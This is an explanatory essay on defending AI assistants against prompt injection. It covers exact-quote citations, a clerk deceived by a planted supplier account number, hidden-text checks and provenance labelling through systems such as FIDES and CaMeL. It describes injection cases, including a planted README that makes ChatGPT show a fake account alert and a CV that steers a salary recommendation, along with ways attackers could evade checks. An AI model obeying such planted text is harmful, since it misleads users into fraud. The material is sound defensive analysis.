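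Copying a quote accurately does not make it true. GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and accurately quoted a page that describes this as the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, human raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported by their quotes, but only 22% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues also passed web pages to the model without filtering out unreliable sources.

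An exact quote may still not support the sentence beside it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model's quotes fully supported 78.3% of its claims. When the support was incomplete, the claim usually included a detail missing from the quote. For example, Claude wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote gave only the dose and purpose.

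Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Claude had read. When a second model searched those sections for it, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, so Claude had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. Telling the models to quote evidence for every point helped most of them but did not close the gap. A missing detail matters more to the clerk because it could be the account number.

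The words may also be irrelevant, as the low scores for matching marked evidence show. And the quoted passage may not have caused the answer. GopherCite writes the answer first and then a quote to go with it, which Menick and colleagues express as:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

The first term on the right gives the probability of the answer before the model has chosen a quote. The model may therefore choose a quote to fit an answer that came from elsewhere. The researchers say they do not try to guarantee that a quote shows why the model gave its answer. Unlike the deletion test, exact copying does not measure how much a quote influenced the answer.

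### Three ways to quote the clerk's sources

Suppose the assistant tells the clerk that Harrow Paper's account ends in 9082, and software adds an exact quote. The clerk could see any of three versions, and the third depends on which line of the file the model selects.

| Version | Quote beside the answer | Label on the quote | What the clerk can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email, with sender | "Our account number now ends in 9082." | Email from an unfamiliar address outside the company | The number came from a stranger |
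| Attacker's email, without sender | "Our account number now ends in 9082." | "Harrow Paper: updated bank details" | The quote appears to confirm the answer |
| Genuine file, line with the number | "Harrow Paper's account number ends in 4417." | Harrow supplier file | The quote contradicts the answer |
| Genuine file, another line | "Harrow Paper is an approved supplier." | Harrow supplier file | The quote does not contain the number |

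Only the version that names the sender shows where the planted claim came from. The label should give the full address, because an attacker can choose "Harrow Paper Accounts" as a display name. The full address would not help if the attacker had broken into Harrow's real mailbox and sent the email from it.

Without the sender, the quote makes the false number more believable, because the clerk sees what looks like evidence but not who wrote it. The email does support the claim, so this is not citation laundering. A developer can easily cause this problem by accident with Citations. Anthropic suggests putting information about a document in the background note, but the software returns the title with a quote and leaves out the note. If the developer uses the subject line as the title and puts the sender's address in the note, Claude will receive the address but the citation will not show it.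 To display the sender, the developer can put the address in the title or use the document's number to look it up.

The version with the genuine file is citation laundering. If the quote includes the account number, the clerk can see the contradiction without opening the file, and a support check could catch it too. So an attacker would want the model to quote a line about Harrow that doesn't include the number. The clerk would then see real words from a real file, which may be more convincing than a bare link.

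How the developer divides the file affects what the model can quote. If "Harrow Paper, bank account" and "4417" are separate units, the model can quote the label without the number. If the whole row is one unit, it has to quote both. Making each sentence a single unit also stops the model from quoting only a few misleading words. For example, if a supplier file includes the warning "Never pay the account ending in 9082", a system that can copy any run of words could quote "pay the account ending in 9082", which is exact but reverses the meaning.

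### Quotes that reveal hidden text

An exact quote can also contain words that the reader cannot see in the original. In Gibney's test of an invoice email with hidden text, a summary that quoted its source for the false amount would have shown readers a sentence missing from the visible email, which would have been much stronger evidence of tampering than a wrong number. Quotes from PDFs could reveal hidden text in the same way, because Citations copies from the text that software extracts, not from the page's appearance.

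Software could check for this. It would display the email or page as a reader would see it, collect the visible text, and warn the user about any quote missing from that text.

This proposal is based on how the systems work and has not been tested. The quoting studies above used material such as medical guidelines, research papers and sports statistics, and none planted hidden text. A test would have to measure false alarms, because harmless emails and web pages also contain hidden text, such as the preview line in a newsletter or a collapsed section of a page. The same email can also look different on a phone and a computer.

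An attacker could try to avoid the check by telling the model to quote a visible sentence or to give no quote. If the visible sentence contains the genuine number, quoting it might still expose the fraud. If the model gives no quote, the assistant could refuse to display payment details until it has a quote that contains them. Encoded text would be harder to disguise, because an exact quote would show a meaningless string of letters and digits instead of a sentence.

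## Displaying outside content separately: rendering by provenance

Exact copying protects only the words inside a quote. The rest of an answer looks the same whether the model composed it or repeated it from a third-party web page. Andi Ahmeti, who investigated the ChatGPT summary attack for Permiso, calls the flaw "a trust boundary problem" in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* and says it was not fundamentally a fault in the model. Attackers need only one way past the model's defences, so Ahmeti argues that the more reliable controls belong in the renderer, which should show where each part of an answer came from and treat it accordingly.

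Ahmeti gives three examples. Links from a summarised page should look different from the assistant's own links. The renderer should not load images from outside content automatically, and it should treat a QR code as a web address rather than as a harmless picture.

Developers could do much of this without tracing any text. A renderer can load images only from addresses on its own list, regardless of who put them in the answer. Links take slightly more work, but software can search the retrieved pages for each link's address and mark the link as outside content if it finds a match. An attacker could defeat that search by telling the model to assemble the address from pieces, so a safer rule would mark every link that the software did not supply.

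Prose is harder to display separately because a renderer cannot determine from a sentence alone who wrote it. The false notice about a new device on the user's account, for example, was an ordinary sentence.

### Labelling text when it arrives

The renderer can identify who wrote a piece of text only if software labels the text on retrieval and keeps the label attached. Security researchers call this information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies it to assistants that use tools such as email search. Code around each tool labels data as the tool reads it. The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and one label can cover a whole search result or a single field. Labeling fields separately is useful for email because a mail server can authenticate the sender's address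 even when an attacker wrote the body.

For web pages, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling text by the site it came from. That would not have helped much with Permiso's planted README, because it was on GitHub, where anyone can publish. The label would also have to name the project's owner.

A mistake in assigning labels affects every later step. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how labels are assigned. They note that FIDES treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten. Labels are also wrong if someone tricks the user into pasting in outside text. If the clerk copied the attacker's email into the chat to ask about it, the software would record the clerk as the author.

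Labels also have to stay attached to content saved in the assistant's memory. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give an example close to the clerk's. On Monday a user asks an assistant to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. Their system stores the label with the number and restores both together. Without the label, the number would look on Tuesday like something the assistant already knew.

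### Why the model should not draw the boundary

The easiest way to separate outside text is to ask the model to put it in a quote block or under its own heading. This can fail because outside text can also influence the model's formatting. In the README, Permiso planted instructions for ChatGPT to answer in two sections, along with a claim that this format overrode all other instructions. The first section, "Page Summary", contained a genuine summary, and the second, "Account", contained the false alert. A reader would naturally assume that the first section described the page and that the alert came from ChatGPT.

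A model under an attacker's control could misuse a quote block in the same way. It could omit the block, end it early, or fill it with a harmless sentence from the page and put a false claim outside it. The boundary therefore has to be a separate part of the interface that nothing in the model's text can open, close or restyle.

Software also needs its own record of what belongs inside the boundary, because models report their sources poorly, as Naphade's test showed. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a model for the line numbers behind its answers, roughly half of what it gave was unverifiable.

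### What browsers and email programs do

Web browsers have long had a boundary of this kind. The browser displays the address bar at the top of the window, and an ordinary web page can draw only in the area below it. A page can imitate a bank's website perfectly, but it cannot change the address above, because the browser takes the address from its own record of the site it loaded.

A page can still draw a picture of a browser window, with a false address bar, inside its own area. A steered model could likewise write something that resembles the assistant's official panel. Designers can make this harder by reserving certain colours and icons for software, and by putting the real panel where the model's text never appears. Even then, some people will not look at the panel, just as phishing sites still catch victims who have the true address in front of them.

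Many companies also put an "External" tag or a coloured banner on email from outside. The mail system labels messages based on how they arrived, so an attacker cannot avoid the label by changing the wording. However, the sender's styling code may be able to hide a banner that the mail server inserts into the message itself, though it cannot affect a tag that the email program draws beside the sender's name.

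These labels don't reliably distinguish fraudulent messages from legitimate ones. Harrow Paper's real accounts department gets the same tag as the thief, and a message from a colleague's hijacked mailbox gets no tag.

An assistant's summary can also omit the tag that marks an email as coming from outside. If the email program displays the tag but the assistant reads only the message, the clerk sees the number 9082 in the summary without the warning. Copying the tag into the summary may be the easiest improvement, because the mail system already identifies outside messages.

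| Design | What determines the label | Where the label appears | What the label cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser address bar | The site that the browser loaded | Above the area the page can draw in | Whether the site is honest |
| External-sender label | How the message reached the company | Beside the message or inside it | Which outside senders are genuine |
| Rendering by provenance | Software's record of what it retrieved | Around part of the answer | Which source a paraphrase came from |

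### Sentences that mix several sources

A single sentence from an assistant may draw on ten documents, whereas an address bar describes one page and an email tag describes one message. Software that copies a passage can copy its label too, but when the model paraphrases, the software has only the model's input and output to work out the sources.

FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model read. If each label lists the people who could have written the text, the rule is:

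writers(answer) = writers(source 1) ∪ writers(source 2) ∪ … ∪ writers(source n)

Suppose the clerk's search returns the thief's email and the supplier file, which a colleague wrote. The answer's label then names both authors, whether the answer is 4417 or 9082. The names are more informative than the word "untrusted" because the clerk might notice an unfamiliar one, but they don't show which author supplied the number.

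*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the wider result, in which labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them. This happens quickly. If one passage in five comes from outside and the model reads ten independent passages, the chance that at least one is from outside is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If one passage in twenty comes from outside, the chance is still 40%.

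A renderer with no further information has two poor options. It can label the whole answer as outside content, in which case most answers would soon carry the label, or it can drop the label whenever the model paraphrases, which would let an attacker's claim appear unlabeled.

Costa and colleagues describe a method, developed by other researchers, for narrowing the label to fewer inputs. The method estimates which inputs influenced the answer, then has the model answer again from those alone. If the estimate is wrong, the second answer may be worse, but its label still covers everything the model read when writing it. A label based only on the estimate could omit an input that influenced the answer.

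Another approach measures how strongly each passage affects the output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) makes tiny changes to the model's internal representation of a passage and calculates how far the probabilities of the next words move. In the paper's example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, against 27 for the employer's hiring rules and 16 for the rest of the text. A renderer could use such scores to credit the recommendation to the CV. The method missed almost none of the harmful influences in the researchers' security tests.

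It may do worse on the clerk's question. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that measures of this kind contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word it wrote. If the model gives a digit a probability of 80%, the factor is 0.2. At 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, and the source of the digit seems to have had almost no influence. A model that copies an account number from an email probably gives each digit a very high probability.

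Guo's deletion test avoids that factor but has trouble with repeated facts. When content was duplicated, removing passages one at a time scored between 54 and 69 in Xu and colleagues' tests, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Their method, Sightline, scored at least 99. It learns from labelled examples to distinguish inputs the model used from those it only read, based on the model's attention (the weights that control how much each word draws on earlier ones). Rewriting, translating and summarising all count as use, so the method covers paraphrase.

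When the researchers set Sightline to miss about 1% of the inputs that an output used, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels. These were a small share of all labels, because only 12% to 14% of inputs went unused in the open-source programs they studied. Even a perfect method would have left labels on at least 86% of inputs. An assistant that retrieves ten passages and uses two would have far more unnecessary labels to remove.

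Sightline also evaluates each output as a whole, but a renderer would need a result for each sentence. The 1% figure is an average that holds only when new cases resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker has good reason to write something that doesn't resemble them.

### Keeping outside text away from the main model

The other option is to stop the model that writes the answer from reading any outside text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls proposing this in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. One model takes the user's request and can use tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads an email and stores a summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The first model never reads the summary. It passes the name to software, which displays the text.

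CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) develops the idea. The first model turns the request into a short program, and an interpreter runs the program and tags every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record each value's source and who may read it. FIDES also stores untrusted values under names, but only when showing them to the first model would lower the conversation's trust level.

In one FIDES example, a user asks about a hotel in Paris and wants a reservation if its rating is above 4. The assistant's reply contains its own sentences and a placeholder for the summary of the reviews. If software fills the placeholder, the software can track exactly where the outside text begins and ends and could draw a box around that text. The reviews could not change where the box begins or ends, because the model that placed the placeholder never read them.

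Costa and colleagues did not test such a box, but they mention that an interface element could display the label or the system could block the text. SPA blocks text. It checks each item before display and replaces any that breaks the company's policy with a marker showing that something is missing, but still displays the rest of the answer. A strict policy would hide 9082 from the clerk, but it would also hide account details that real suppliers had emailed, so a box with the sender's address seems more useful for this job.

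The text inside the box can still be false. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to stop attackers from making an assistant take actions or leak data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's paper explicitly excludes from its goals attacks that only change text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. FIDES has the same limit. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the second model return an empty summary. They also do not claim to stop an attack that makes the assistant recommend a destination as "incredibly gorgeous", since it triggers no action and leaks no data.

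Restricting the second model's output helps a little. If it may return only an account number, it cannot return a false security alert, but it can still return 9082. If it reads the supplier file and the email together, the number it returns gets both labels. A developer could instead run it separately on each source, so that 4417 gets the file's label and 9082 gets the email's, but ten sources would require ten runs.

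Splitting the work also makes the assistant less capable. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no security policies, FIDES completed 63.5% of office tasks, compared with 75.0% for an ordinary design. On banking tasks, the figures were 65.0% and 98.8%. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored values, and the stronger o1 handled them better, so current models would probably lose less capability.

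### Whether readers would notice the boundary

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes the side panels in ChatGPT and NotebookLM as a common pattern. These panels separate the sources from the answer, but they don't distinguish outside text within the answer. A planted claim would still appear in the main column, in the same type as everything else.

Two recent experiments tested displays related to provenance rendering, though neither put a boundary around outside text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, showed readers how densely a text was supported by verified claims. Among the study's 81 participants, those who saw an idealised version of this display distinguished truth from fabrication far better, with a difference of 1.82 standard deviations. Those who saw no signal could not detectably tell the two apart. The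 result suggests that readers can use a clear, reliable visual signal. But marking verified claims is much closer to marking truth than labelling origin would be.

*PaperTrail* (2026) is less encouraging. It broke an assistant's answers into claims and compared each with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. They valued the checks in principle but made little real use of them because of delays, a complicated interface and the kind of time pressure a clerk with fifty invoices would face.

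A box around outside text would require less effort from readers than either display, because they wouldn't have to compare evidence. It might also be easier to ignore. Any test of the box would need to run for weeks, since people who notice a label on the first day may have stopped noticing it by the hundredth answer.

### Clutter and the meaning of unlabelled text

Users are likely to stop paying attention to labels they see often. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design," the CaMeL paper, raises a similar concern in a passage Willison quotes, about fatigue among users who have to approve one action after another. A label is even easier to ignore than a request for approval, because the user can carry on without clicking anything. For someone who pays suppliers, nearly every important fact comes from outside the company, so a general "outside content" box would surround most of the screen.

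Designers could keep the strongest labels for content that people act on, such as payment details, links and security alerts. For example, software could print the sender's full address beside the number 9082, along with the date the company first received a message from that address. This would give the clerk information specific to that number, which a coloured box cannot do. The software would have to recognise account numbers in the model's prose, which is simpler than deciding who influenced every sentence.

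Once readers learn that a box means outside text, they may wrongly assume that any text without a box comes from the company or has been checked. It may be text that the clerk pasted in, data that someone forgot to label, or a case that a method such as Sightline misses. A colleague may have copied the thief's number into an internal message, which software would correctly label as internal. The model may also have made a mistake.

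The wording of the label can limit this misunderstanding. A label such as "From an email sent by someone outside the company" describes only the text inside the box. Calling the remaining text "trusted" or putting a tick beside it would wrongly suggest that the software had checked it.
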